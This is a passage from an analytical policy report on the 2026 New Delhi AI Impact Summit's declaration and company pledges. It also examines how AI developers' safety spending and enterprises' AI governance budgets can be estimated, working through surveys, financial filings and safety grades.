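Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, 6 in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi one. They don't explain their method, so the Seoul and Paris figures might or might not include the adjective "safe" or names such as "AI Safety Summit". The Seoul figure also leaves out the ministers' longer statement. The counts are more reliable as evidence of a trend than as exact measurements.

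The New Delhi word counts below cover the text from the preamble to the conclusion, excluding headings and the list of endorsers. They include other forms of a word, so "deploying" counts as "deploy".

| Word | Occurrences | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| safety | 0 | |
| risk | 0 | |
| security | 2 | Security of AI systems |
| deploy | 2 | Countries' ability to use AI |
| adopt | 7 | Wider use of AI (6), technical solutions for security (1) |

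By contrast, the Bletchley Declaration repeats "risk" and "safety" and spells out the threats from frontier systems, as the transatlantic policy institute CEPA notes. A count of zero is also easier to interpret than the other counts because it doesn't depend on the length of the text.

Word counts can mislead, though. In the text published by the UK government, the Bletchley signatories wanted AI to be "designed, developed, deployed, and used, in a manner that is safe". A search for "deploy" would count this sentence about safety as evidence of interest in deployment. A search of the same declaration for "security" would find "food security". One of the seven uses of "adopt" in the New Delhi text refers to putting security measures in place, which is safety work.

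The working group had "Safe" in its name, but the corresponding heading in the New Delhi declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". The change matters because the declaration doesn't name the same dangers as in 2023 under the new heading. In Seoul, ministers had written about models that help people make biological weapons or evade human oversight, and the New Delhi text contains nothing comparable. The text drops these dangers rather than describing them in weaker terms.

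A count cannot show why that happened. The organisers may have thought safety unimportant, or they may have accepted weaker language to get more signatures. A count also cannot show what governments did afterwards.

### Ninety countries, including the two that refused in Paris

Reports give 88, 91 or 92 endorsers because governments kept joining. On 21 February, the day after the summit closed, Vaishnaw announced 88 endorsers, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined soon afterwards, which made 91. The foreign ministry's list now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. Singh and colleagues write of "92 countries, the EU, and the IFAD", which counts the two organisations twice.

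The list includes China and the United States, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Twelve of the countries are African, up from seven in Paris and three at Bletchley, but Nigeria, which had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, is missing.

The declaration had to ask little of these governments for all of them to accept it. CEPA argues that the breadth was "by design", because the declaration creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. The clearest evidence is that the United States signed it even though Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said at the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Brookings takes this as a sign that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

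The wording had also changed in ways that suited Washington. Reports from Paris had suggested that the Americans disliked the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", both of which were in the title of the Paris statement. The New Delhi declaration uses neither word, nor "governance". Their absence makes the American signature less surprising, though it doesn't prove that American negotiators had the words removed.

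Britain's decision to sign is harder to explain. The government had called the Paris statement too weak on global governance and national security, and the New Delhi text is no clearer on either subject, though it does emphasise security, the word Britain had chosen for its renamed institute. The decision lends some support to those who doubted the British explanation in 2025.

India's defenders can fairly reply that a weak text signed by the United States and China keeps both in talks that either could leave. However, both had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, so a text can have broad support and still have substance. The main change by 2026 was in the American government, and India had no control over that.

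### What the companies promised

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues say 13 companies signed them. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket.

The companies made two voluntary promises. The first was to publish anonymised, aggregated statistics on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. According to Kumar's *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (2026), companies may do this directly or through international collaborations. The second was to work with governments and local organisations on testing how well AI performs in underrepresented languages and cultures. The companies kept "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies", according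 to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026).

Neither report of the announcement mentions a deadline, a minimum number of languages or anyone to check the results. The Seoul commitments had a deadline and, at least on paper, an obligation to stop if a model was too dangerous. Nothing the companies promised in New Delhi would require them to delay a product, so the promises are weak evidence of their priorities. The usage promise required little that was new, at least from Anthropic, which was already publishing data on how people used its models before the summit. Transformer describes the Indian proposal as modelled on that work.

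The language promise also affects safety. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) explain why translating an English test isn't enough. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries, so a health test translated from English may leave out questions that Indian patients would ask. A model could pass the test and still give them bad advice about symptoms. The paper also cites Microsoft research that found some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one test.

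They call the promise a "massive step forward" but worry that it will become a box-ticking exercise. To prevent this, they recommended at the end of April 2026, two months after the summit, that local experts help design the tests, independent researchers run some of them, and companies regularly publish detailed results.

Public accounts from that spring describe promises rather than results. A government press release of 27 March, Digital India's *'Ask Our Experts' Showcases Key Outcomes of India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), lists the commitments as an outcome of the summit but gives no examples of delivery. Tech Policy Press's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* found many of the summit's initiatives at an early stage. Two months is a short time to build a good test in a language that has few, so this isn't evidence that companies broke their word. But without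 a record of what each company was doing in February 2026, it will be hard to tell later which work resulted from the promises.

### Access as a question of governance

Supporters of the Indian agenda say it did address governance, because wider access to AI resources gives a country some power over the technology. Nolan reports that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A country with no chips, no data in its own languages and no engineers who understand the systems can't test what it buys, adapt it or switch supplier, so it has to live with decisions made by foreign companies and governments. Singh and colleagues conclude that diffusion and development are legitimate aims for international cooperation and shouldn't have to wait until safety questions are settled.

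Waiting to use AI can also harm people. If a tool could help an overstretched clinic find more cases of a disease, patients lose out for as long as the clinic doesn't have it. Safety debates that cover only the harm from using AI leave this out.

The Global AI Impact Commons is the most practical result of this thinking. It records what successful projects achieved and the money, technology and staff they needed, so that other countries can copy them. One entry describes Adalat AI, an Indian courtroom tool that African countries with similar legal systems are now piloting. Carnegie India, which helped the working group behind the commons, suggests adding failed projects. This would make the collection much more useful for safety, because hospitals, for example, could also learn about failures like Epic's sepsis model.

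The weakness in the argument is that a country can have access to AI without controlling it. *Beyond Impact Lingo* (Deshmukh and Samdub, 2026), published by the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, warns that "democratizing" AI may only mean handing out terminals for a system that someone else still runs. Kratsios offered something close to this. He defined sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology", and his government proposed that countries build their own systems on American chips, cloud services and models. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, argued in New Delhi that every government and hospital running AI needs access to its "turn-on and turn-off button". Cheap access to a foreign model gives a country useful services but not the power to turn the model on or off.

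### Rights groups and safety groups

Amnesty International objected to the deployments themselves. Its *Global/India* (2026) contrasts the summit's rhetoric with facial recognition in Hyderabad and an automated system in the state of Telangana that, by Amnesty's account, shuts thousands of people out of welfare for food, income and housing. In these cases AI reached poor people at scale, which was the summit's aim, but harmed them. Amnesty wants laws that prohibit uses incompatible with human rights, and it considers the summits "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at producing them. The phrase "human rights" doesn't appear in the New Delhi declaration.

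Deshmukh and Samdub similarly complain that the commitments are vague and focused on adoption. They want to keep the language of impact because they agree that technology can help people, but they want evidence for the claims and want the communities concerned to decide what to build.

The Indian government defends the voluntary approach. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, argued that voluntary pledges are more effective (Das and Grover, 2026). His argument is reasonable for the declaration, since a binding text would almost certainly have lost the support of the United States. It is much less convincing for a welfare system run by an Indian state, which Indian law could regulate without other countries' agreement.

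Safety groups worried more about the breadth of the agenda. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, which organises international discussions on governance, told Transformer that seven working groups were too many and that the broader agenda might dilute what had started at Bletchley. After the summit, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of those discussions had reached the official outcome.

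Abhishek Singh disagreed that the organisers had neglected safety, which he said "remained on the table". But he told Transformer that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" because in two years "the worst has not come true". This is weak evidence about frontier risk, since the Bletchley warnings mostly concerned models that didn't exist yet. A week before Transformer's article, Anthropic and OpenAI had said they could no longer rule out serious risks from their newest models.

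Lucia Velasco, who had studied the future of the summit series, proposed with colleagues to split it in two. A small group of the countries and companies that lead in AI would discuss the safety of advanced systems, and a larger group would work on the public benefits. She told Transformer that an AI superpower has little incentive to discuss national security with countries far from the frontier. The plan would protect time for safety but bring back the problem of representation at Bletchley and Seoul. Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa thinks that safety discussions have drawn too little on expertise from the Global South. At the summit, she and partner organisations launched an AI safety research network for those countries, which could give them more to contribute to the small group if they were included.

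### More safety than in Paris

Some observers were more positive. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, Ashley Casovan (2026) of the IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, reported more interest in global cooperation and shared tools than Casovan had expected, and wrote that it "almost seemed like a shift back" to the discussions at the first summit. Transformer had predicted a slight improvement on the Paris summit because safety had its own working group with its own products. Brookings described panels on testing and transparency, where speakers discussed how new models outgrow existing tests.

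Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long campaigned on AI safety, thought it was a good sign that the companies had made any commitments, and hoped these would lead to binding agreements between governments. The agreements he wants would have to cover dangers that the New Delhi commitments don't mention.

These observers and the critics were partly describing different parts of the summit. Most of the favourable evidence comes from panels, working groups and side events, while most of the criticism concerns the declaration and the pledges. Alanoca and Okolo note that as the official programme has narrowed, meetings outside it, such as AI Safety Connect, have become more established venues for people who work on safety and ethics. These meetings keep the experts close to the summit, but the governments that negotiate the declaration don't have to attend them.

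## 2025 to 2026: estimates of what AI developers spend on safety

Budgets would be better evidence of companies' priorities than pledges, but no leading AI developer appears to publish its safety budget, its number of safety staff, or the share of its compute they use. OpenAI came closest in 2023, when it pledged a fifth of its compute to safety, but it didn't say how much it had used when senators asked about the pledge a year later. Outsiders have had to estimate priorities from company accounts, published research and expert grades, none of which measures safety spending directly.

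### Accounts without a line for safety

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, broke down the spending of three developers for which it could find data. The figures below are in millions of US dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total spending | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Compute for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
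| Compute for running models for customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | | 86 | 48 |

The two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts before listing their shares in January 2026. Epoch compiled the Anthropic column from press reports of the company's projections and calls it "somewhat speculative".

Anthropic has since published its own figures, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 for its first public sale of shares. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025. That implies costs of about $12.65 billion, nearly $3 billion more than Epoch's total. Epoch started from a projected loss that excludes depreciation, which may explain some of the gap. The compute figures are much closer. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*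 reports $7.3 billion for compute and infrastructure, while Epoch estimated $6.8 billion.

Better accounts would not necessarily show more about safety spending, because these categories describe what a company bought and not why. Anthropic's compute costs include cloud fees, data-centre space, equipment leases and energy. An hour on a chip costs the same and goes on the same bill whether a researcher uses it to test a model's knowledge of pathogens or to train the next product.

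The same is true of OpenAI. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter, OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show costs of $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. This breakdown by recipient doesn't help anyone check the pledge of a fifth.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) tells investors that the law requires the company to balance their financial interests against the responsible development of AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. This allows Anthropic to spend more on safety than shareholders would like, but it doesn't set a minimum. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI industry, read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and thought the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". Companies write prospectuses to sell shares, so the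 filing's tone is weak evidence of what Anthropic does.

### Which work counts as safety

Even a company that wanted to publish a safety budget would have trouble deciding what to include. The usual way of training a chatbot on people's preferences illustrates the problem:

1. People compare pairs of answers from the model and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices.
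3. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly.

People rating a chatbot's answers tend to prefer ones that address their question, and the developer's instructions usually tell them to prefer a refusal when someone asks how to make a poison. The same training run therefore makes the chatbot more useful and less dangerous. Nobody can divide the cost between usefulness and safety, because each adjustment to the model may contribute to both. Some of the training may even make the model less safe, since people also like flattery.

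Other work can also serve both safety and commercial purposes. Protecting a model's weights from theft keeps them from both terrorists and competitors. Developers can use tests of a model's hacking skills to design safeguards and to identify capabilities they can market. Research on why a model makes mistakes may help its developer catch deception or sell a more reliable product.

Suppose a developer has a research and development budget of $1 billion and spends $300 million of it on four kinds of work that some people might call safety.

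| Work | Cost | Safety share if the company counts this row and those above it |
|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling future models | $20 million | 2% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities, and safeguards against misuse | $60 million | 8% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | $70 million | 15% |
| Training on people's preferences | $150 million | 30% |

The company could defend any of these percentages. A critic who wanted to show that it neglects safety would choose 2%, and its press office would probably choose 30%.

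One solution is to count only work that the company would not have done for commercial reasons. That would exclude most preference training and some of the security budget. But it requires a guess about what the company would have done if it didn't care about safety, and the people best placed to make that guess are its employees. A simpler solution is to publish the four rows separately and let readers add up the ones they accept.

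### Counting research papers

Publications are easier to count than spending. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), a self-published study, collected the titles of 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, up to the end of 2025. A language model estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, and the study fitted a trend for each company. The estimated share of safety work was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

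The fall at Anthropic surprised the study's author, who concluded that the company's reputation for safety came mostly from its work around 2023. That conclusion is much stronger than the data support. The study didn't cover Anthropic's separate alignment website, where the company publishes a lot of its safety research. The samples are also small, and the uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlap or nearly do. The study counts a short blog post and a year-long project as one publication each, which its author considers its biggest fault.

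Secrecy is a more general problem for this method. Companies publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable, because rivals could use it, but they have less reason to hide safety research. Suppose a laboratory completes 100 projects a year, of which 10 are about safety. If it publishes all 10 and 40 of the others, safety makes up 20% of its publications. If it later publishes only 10 of the others, the share rises to 50%, although it is doing the same work. OpenAI's rising share might therefore reflect more safety research, less openness about other research, or both.

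A larger, field-wide count uses every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A language model classified 2,328 of 55,794 papers as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
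| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose more than a hundredfold and their share about 25-fold. Even many classifier mistakes could hardly explain an increase of this size. Some of the increase may reflect a change in vocabulary, because a researcher who studied how to fool image classifiers in 2019 might describe similar work as AI safety today. The line between safety and neighbouring subjects such as fairness or factual accuracy is also blurred. Still, safety research at these conferences has clearly grown faster than the conferences themselves.

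But most of that growth came from people outside the AI companies. Google DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers to 74 and Anthropic researchers to 51. Together, the three companies worked on at most about a tenth of the papers, although the count misses some affiliations. The share of safety papers with a known link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. The conference figures are therefore good evidence of growing academic interest in safety, but not of how companies spend their money.

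The papers are also unevenly spread across subjects. Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 of the 2,328, and alignment training methods account for another 457. Only 55 are about tests for dangerous capabilities, and three are about biological risk. Much of this work doesn't appear at conferences, because companies and government institutes often publish their test results in their own reports. Still, a rising number of papers doesn't mean that researchers are studying the dangers ministers named in Seoul.

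Staff numbers would avoid some of these problems, since even a secretive company has to employ people. There seems to be no reliable headcount for 2026 that covers several companies and uses one definition. Outsiders have only partial figures, such as the former researcher's 2024 estimate that OpenAI had lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff. People who work on safety part of the time also raise the same question as preference training, because someone has to decide how much of their salary counts as safety spending.

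### Grades instead of budgets

The AI Safety Index relies on reviewers' judgments of what companies do instead of estimating what they spend. The Future of Life Institute gave its seven reviewers evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests of dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. None of the indicators measures a budget or headcount. The reviewers graded each company in each area they covered, and the institute averaged the grades.

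In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C-plus, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D-plus, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The highest grade for preparing for systems that match or exceed human abilities was a D-plus, which Anthropic and OpenAI received.

Eight of the nine companies had also received grades in winter 2025. Since then, Meta's grade had risen, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen, and the other three had not changed. The institute had also changed its method, adding one indicator on serious incidents and another on military uses of AI, and a new reviewer had joined the panel. Some companies might therefore have received lower grades in 2026 for things they were already doing in 2025.

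Companies that disclose little also tend to get low grades, and the institute admits that it has difficulty distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, did not, and its grade fell from a D to an F. The institute reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which is a serious criticism but doesn't show that xAI has no such team. The institute left some practices out of its comparison, including investment in protecting model weights, which companies rarely disclose.

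Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit the way it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, so it can't monitor or recall every copy. This explains some missing safeguards, but it doesn't justify less testing before release or explain why Mistral didn't answer the survey.

The grades are more useful than a budget in one respect, because a company can spend a lot on safety and do it badly. But they can't show whether safety work is being crowded out. If OpenAI's grade falls, the company may have cut its safety work, or the work may have grown too slowly to keep up with more powerful models and stricter reviewers.

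### The proposal for a one-third floor

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Bengio, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers proposed that big technology companies and public funders spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

Epoch's breakdown gives a rough idea of the sums. A third of Anthropic's research compute in 2025 would have been about $1.4 billion. If all of its spending on staff and other costs also counted as research and development, which it surely didn't, the floor would have been about $2.3 billion. For Z.ai, a third of research compute would have been $61 million in half a year, more than twice its revenue. But Z.ai spent almost seven times its revenue on research compute, using investors' money, so the floor would have required it to redirect spending rather than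 raise more.

The best argument for a minimum level of safety spending is that companies will otherwise spend too little. They would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, and a company that spends more on safety than its rivals may fall behind them. If every company had to meet the same minimum, this disadvantage would mostly disappear. A minimum set as a percentage of the budget would also rise as the budget grew, unlike OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of the compute it had secured "to date".

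Opponents can point out that nobody has shown that a third is the right amount, and that a developer of small translation models presumably needs less than a company whose next model might help someone build a weapon. A sudden increase could also require more qualified people than are available. A company that had to go from 5% to 33% within a year would probably spend much of the money on whatever was easiest to buy, such as more compute for preference training.

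Defining safety spending is a worse problem. The hypothetical developer above is already at 30% on the widest count, so it could reach the floor by relabelling another $34 million. The researchers' phrase "safety and ethical use" makes this easier, because ethical use can cover almost any effort to make a product behave well. Companies could also classify less of their spending as research and development, which would lower the amount they must spend on safety to reach one third. An auditor could catch the crudest tricks, but only with rules about what counts, and writing those rules would take most of the effort.

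A spending rule also ignores the cost of delaying work for safety, which can be far higher than the cost of a research team. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The cost of a delay like that would not count toward the third.

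Companies' incentives are a strong reason to require a minimum level of safety spending, but that spending is hard to measure. A smaller minimum for a narrow category, such as the first two rows of the hypothetical budget, would be harder to meet by relabelling other work than a minimum of a third of the whole budget. Governments would first need companies to publish their spending in those categories for a few years, because nobody outside the companies knows whether a narrow minimum of 5% would be demanding or trivial.

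### Why dilution is more likely than displacement

The figures don't support the claim that safety work has shrunk across the industry. Safety papers have multiplied, and most of the large developers continue to publish safety research and test their models. Safety work may still have been displaced in particular places. The best-documented case involves a single team, OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was refused compute.

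Dilution is more plausible, especially for compute, because the total has grown so quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts OpenAI's data-centre capacity into equivalent numbers of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. By this measure, which Epoch calls tentative, OpenAI had about 100,000 at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A safety team with the equivalent of 20,000 H100s at the end of 2023 would have had a fifth of the total. With the same allocation two years later it would have had 1.2%, and it would have needed 340,000 to keep its original share.

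Anthropic has grown at a similar pace. According to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), its compute and infrastructure costs for January to September were $14.4 billion higher than in the same months of 2025, an increase of 329%. Safety compute at Anthropic would have had to more than quadruple in a year to keep the same share of the total. It may have done so, since a company can reassign chips faster than it can hire researchers, but no published figure shows that it did.

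Some of this growth has little to do with research priorities, because much of the compute runs models for paying customers (about 40% of Anthropic's in 2025, by Epoch's estimate). If a company serves twice as many customers and leaves its research unchanged, safety's share of total compute will fall even though the company's research priorities are the same. Safety's share of research compute is therefore a better measure of priorities. Its share of total compute still has some value, because more customers also means more misuse to watch for.

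The same accounts support the argument that deployment pays for safety. Anthropic's compute costs fell from 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later. Mowshowitz calculates that the company still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. That cash isn't spare, because Anthropic also has about $895 billion of purchase and lease commitments, almost all for computing. But revenue from customers lets it afford a much larger safety budget than it could in 2023, when its revenue was $41 million. Anthropic's published figures don't show how much it spends on safety.

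If Anthropic's shares start trading, the company will have to report its finances every quarter, giving outsiders a regular total to compare with its safety work. It could also report the hours of compute its safety teams used, with a fixed definition and an outside auditor. This would not obviously reveal trade secrets, and within a year outsiders could tell whether safety's share was rising or falling at one of the largest developers.

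## 2022 to 2026: what organisations that use AI, and governments, spend on governance

Frontier developers publish no safety budgets, but consulting firms have surveyed banks, hospitals and manufacturers about what they spend on governing the AI they use. These firms also sell governance advice or software, and the executives who answer are often describing their own work. Governments publish budgets for their AI programmes, which are easier to check. Those budgets can still mislead, because the same budget can cover both a small team of testers and a data centre.

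### More policies, few mature programmes

Some of the broadest figures are in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). They come from a survey that Stanford ran with the consulting firm McKinsey. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), about 500 organisations answered between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or investment decisions. The survey left out China.

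The share of organisations with no policy on "responsible AI", the survey's term for governance and ethics, fell from 24% to 11% in a year. The share with no department primarily responsible for governance fell from 9% to 5%. McKinsey also scored each organisation's practices from 1 to 4. At level 2 an organisation is still working its practices into daily operations, and at level 3 it has all the necessary ones in place. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3, but only about a third of organisations reached level 3 in strategy, governance or the control of agents.

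Organisations recognised more risks than they acted on. Of the respondents, 44% considered unintended actions by AI systems, the main danger with agents, a relevant risk, but only 29% were working to reduce it. Among organisations that had experienced an AI incident, the share rating their response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%, according to Stanford HAI. This is weak evidence of declining satisfaction, because only 8% of organisations reported an incident. In a sample of 500 that is about 40 organisations, so a ten-point fall represents about four of them.

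In the survey, about 80% of organisations with revenue below $1 billion expected to invest less than $5 million in responsible AI, while 41% of those with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more. The big companies' budgets look smaller as a share of revenue. For a company with revenue of $30 billion, spending $25 million on governance amounts to 0.08% of revenue, while for one with revenue of $400 million, spending $2 million amounts to 0.5%.

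More respondents named a lack of knowledge and training as an obstacle (59%) than a lack of money or other resources (48%). In 2025 the IAPP reported a similar shortage of people, based on a survey of more than 670 respondents from 45 countries and territories. About 77% said their organisations were working on AI governance, and nearly all expected to need more staff for it. The IAPP trains and certifies such staff, and its partner in the survey, Credo AI, sells governance software. Members of a governance association are also more likely than others to work somewhere that does governance, so 77% is probably too high for companies in general.

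### IBM's estimates of the share

IBM has come closest to measuring governance as a share of AI spending. It also sells AI monitoring software and governance consulting, so it gains if companies spend more on governance.

IBM's research arm, the Institute for Business Value, and the forecasting firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,200 executives in 22 countries in 2021 for *AI ethics in action*. According to MC Press Online's *Responsibility for AI Ethics Shifts from Tech Silo to Broader Executive Champions*, 79% of chief executives were prepared to put AI ethics into practice, but less than a quarter of organisations had done so.

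The IBM Institute for Business Value's *The enterprise guide to AI governance* gave the first spending figures, putting AI ethics at 2.9% of all AI spending in 2022 and 4.6% in 2024. A year later, the institute's *The AI ethics trust engine* gave a very different figure for 2024, based on a new survey of 915 executives in 19 countries.

| Year of spending | Share of AI spending | When and how IBM got the figure |
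|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.9% | Published in the 2024 guide |
| 2024 | 4.3% | Projection from a 2024 survey |
| 2024 | 4.6% | Published in the 2024 guide |
| 2024 | 7.0% | Reported by executives in the 2025 survey |
| 2025 | 5.2% | Projection from a 2024 survey |
| 2025 | 5.4% | Expectation in the 2024 guide |
| 2025 | 8.6% | Revised projection in the 2025 survey |

IBM attributes the gap between 4.3% and 7.0% to early results that led companies to spend more than they had planned. That may be part of it, but the two surveys had different samples, and executives reporting past spending may have counted items that others left out when forecasting. The share probably did rise, since all the figures point upward, but the 2.9% and the 7.0% come from different publications and don't establish that it more than doubled in two years.

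It is also unclear what executives counted. IBM asked them to include training, tools, staff, outside consultants and research. Its definition of AI ethics covers privacy, fairness, robustness, environmental sustainability and more, so one company might include the cost of making a chatbot less likely to crash and another might not. Some of the spending was clearly for governance. At one financial services firm, for example, a team reviewed all 165 pieces of information that a credit-scoring model used to set loan prices, and removed three because they had no causal link to a borrower's ability to repay.

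Governance can be a rising share of AI spending and still be a small amount of money. Executives in IBM's 2025 survey estimated that AI took up 10% to 12% of their technology budgets, so 7% of AI spending would be less than 1% of the technology budget. Governance's share could also fall quickly if AI budgets grow faster than governance spending. Executives in a 2026 IBM study expect AI to rise from just under 15% of technology budgets in 2025 to nearly 25% in 2027, according to People Matters, a human-resources publication. If a company with a constant technology budget of $100 million spends $15 million on AI and 7% of that on governance, its governance budget is $1.05 million. If its AI spending rises to $25 million, the same governance budget would be 4.2% of AI spending, and keeping the 7% share would take $1.75 million.

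A company can have a budget for AI governance and still govern poorly. Only 43% of the executives in the 2025 survey said their organisations had even partly adopted AI ethics principles, and 34% said they trained employees in AI ethics. More than half (53%) thought their governing bodies for AI ethics were ineffective. IBM also found that 62% of organisations experienced regular tension between business goals and ethical values. This is the most direct evidence in these surveys that deployment and governance compete inside firms that use AI, though it doesn't show which usually takes priority.

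### Firms that govern more also deploy more

IBM and McKinsey report that companies with more governance get more out of AI. In a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, IBM (2026) found that organisations with controls built into their AI systems deployed 16 times more agents than those relying on manual governance, and had 18% higher operating margins. In the 2025 survey, the quarter of organisations that devoted the largest share of AI spending to ethics (at least 10%) credited AI with about 30% more operating profit than the quarter that devoted the least (5% or less).

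The 30% is a relative difference. If AI raised profits by 6% at the low-spending companies, it would have raised them by 7.8% at the high-spending ones. The profit figures are executives' own estimates of AI's contribution, which few companies can calculate reliably.

McKinsey similarly found that organisations that invested at least $25 million in responsible AI were far more likely to attribute more than 5% of their operating profit to AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. They came from 97 countries, and McKinsey weighted their answers by each country's share of world output (IDM, *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*). Among respondents from companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisations were scaling agents in at least one department, up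 from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%.

Tinkoff and colleagues also identified 92 "high performers", who attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. Their organisations were more likely than others to scale agents and to work to reduce risks, especially unauthorised actions by AI systems. They spent more on AI and were nearly three times as likely to have redesigned their work around it.

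McKinsey's survey of 500 organisations doesn't provide enough evidence for its conclusion that responsible AI "is not a tax on innovation but a key enabler of sustained value creation". The simplest alternative explanation is company size, because large companies have more money for governance and are also further ahead with agents. The hypothetical figures below assume that governance has no effect on whether a company scales agents.

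| | Spend at least $25 million on governance | Spend less |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 large companies | 400, of which 160 scale agents (40%) | 600, of which 240 scale agents (40%) |
| 1,000 small companies | 50, of which 11 scale agents (22%) | 950, of which 209 scale agents (22%) |
| All 2,000 | 450, of which 171 scale agents (38%) | 1,550, of which 449 scale agents (29%) |

Within each size group, governance spending makes no difference to results. Across all 2,000 companies, the big spenders still appear to do much better, because most of them are large. IBM partly avoids this problem by measuring ethics spending as a share of AI spending, but a company with a long record in AI may well have both a bigger share and better results. IBM itself describes the part of AI's benefit that ethics spending explains as "relatively modest" and thinks the link most likely reflects how mature a company's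 use of AI is.

The causation could also run the other way. A company with 200 agents needs permissions, logs and someone to monitor them, while a company with two can manage with a spreadsheet. Profitable companies can also better afford both agents and the people who check them.

IBM's newest figures suggest that it compared very different kinds of company. People Matters reports that organisations with built-in controls had 25% fewer incidents than those relying on manual governance. If they also ran 16 times as many agents, their incident rate per agent was about one twentieth of the others'. Controls may help a lot, but an effect that large is hard to believe. It is more likely that the companies mean different things by "agent". A software company might count thousands of small automated helpers, for example, while a manufacturer counts a few agents in its accounts department.

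IBM's questions were also worded as if there were benefits to report. The company asked executives "What specific business benefits have you realized from your investment in AI ethics?" and how much various measures had improved "due to AI ethics". McKinsey's trust survey was more balanced, because respondents could choose "slower time-to-market" as an effect of their policies. About 16% did, 19% chose "faster time-to-market", and 20% said the policies had made no significant difference. Many respondents worked in governance and had some reason to speak well of it, which makes the near tie between "slower" and "faster" more informative.

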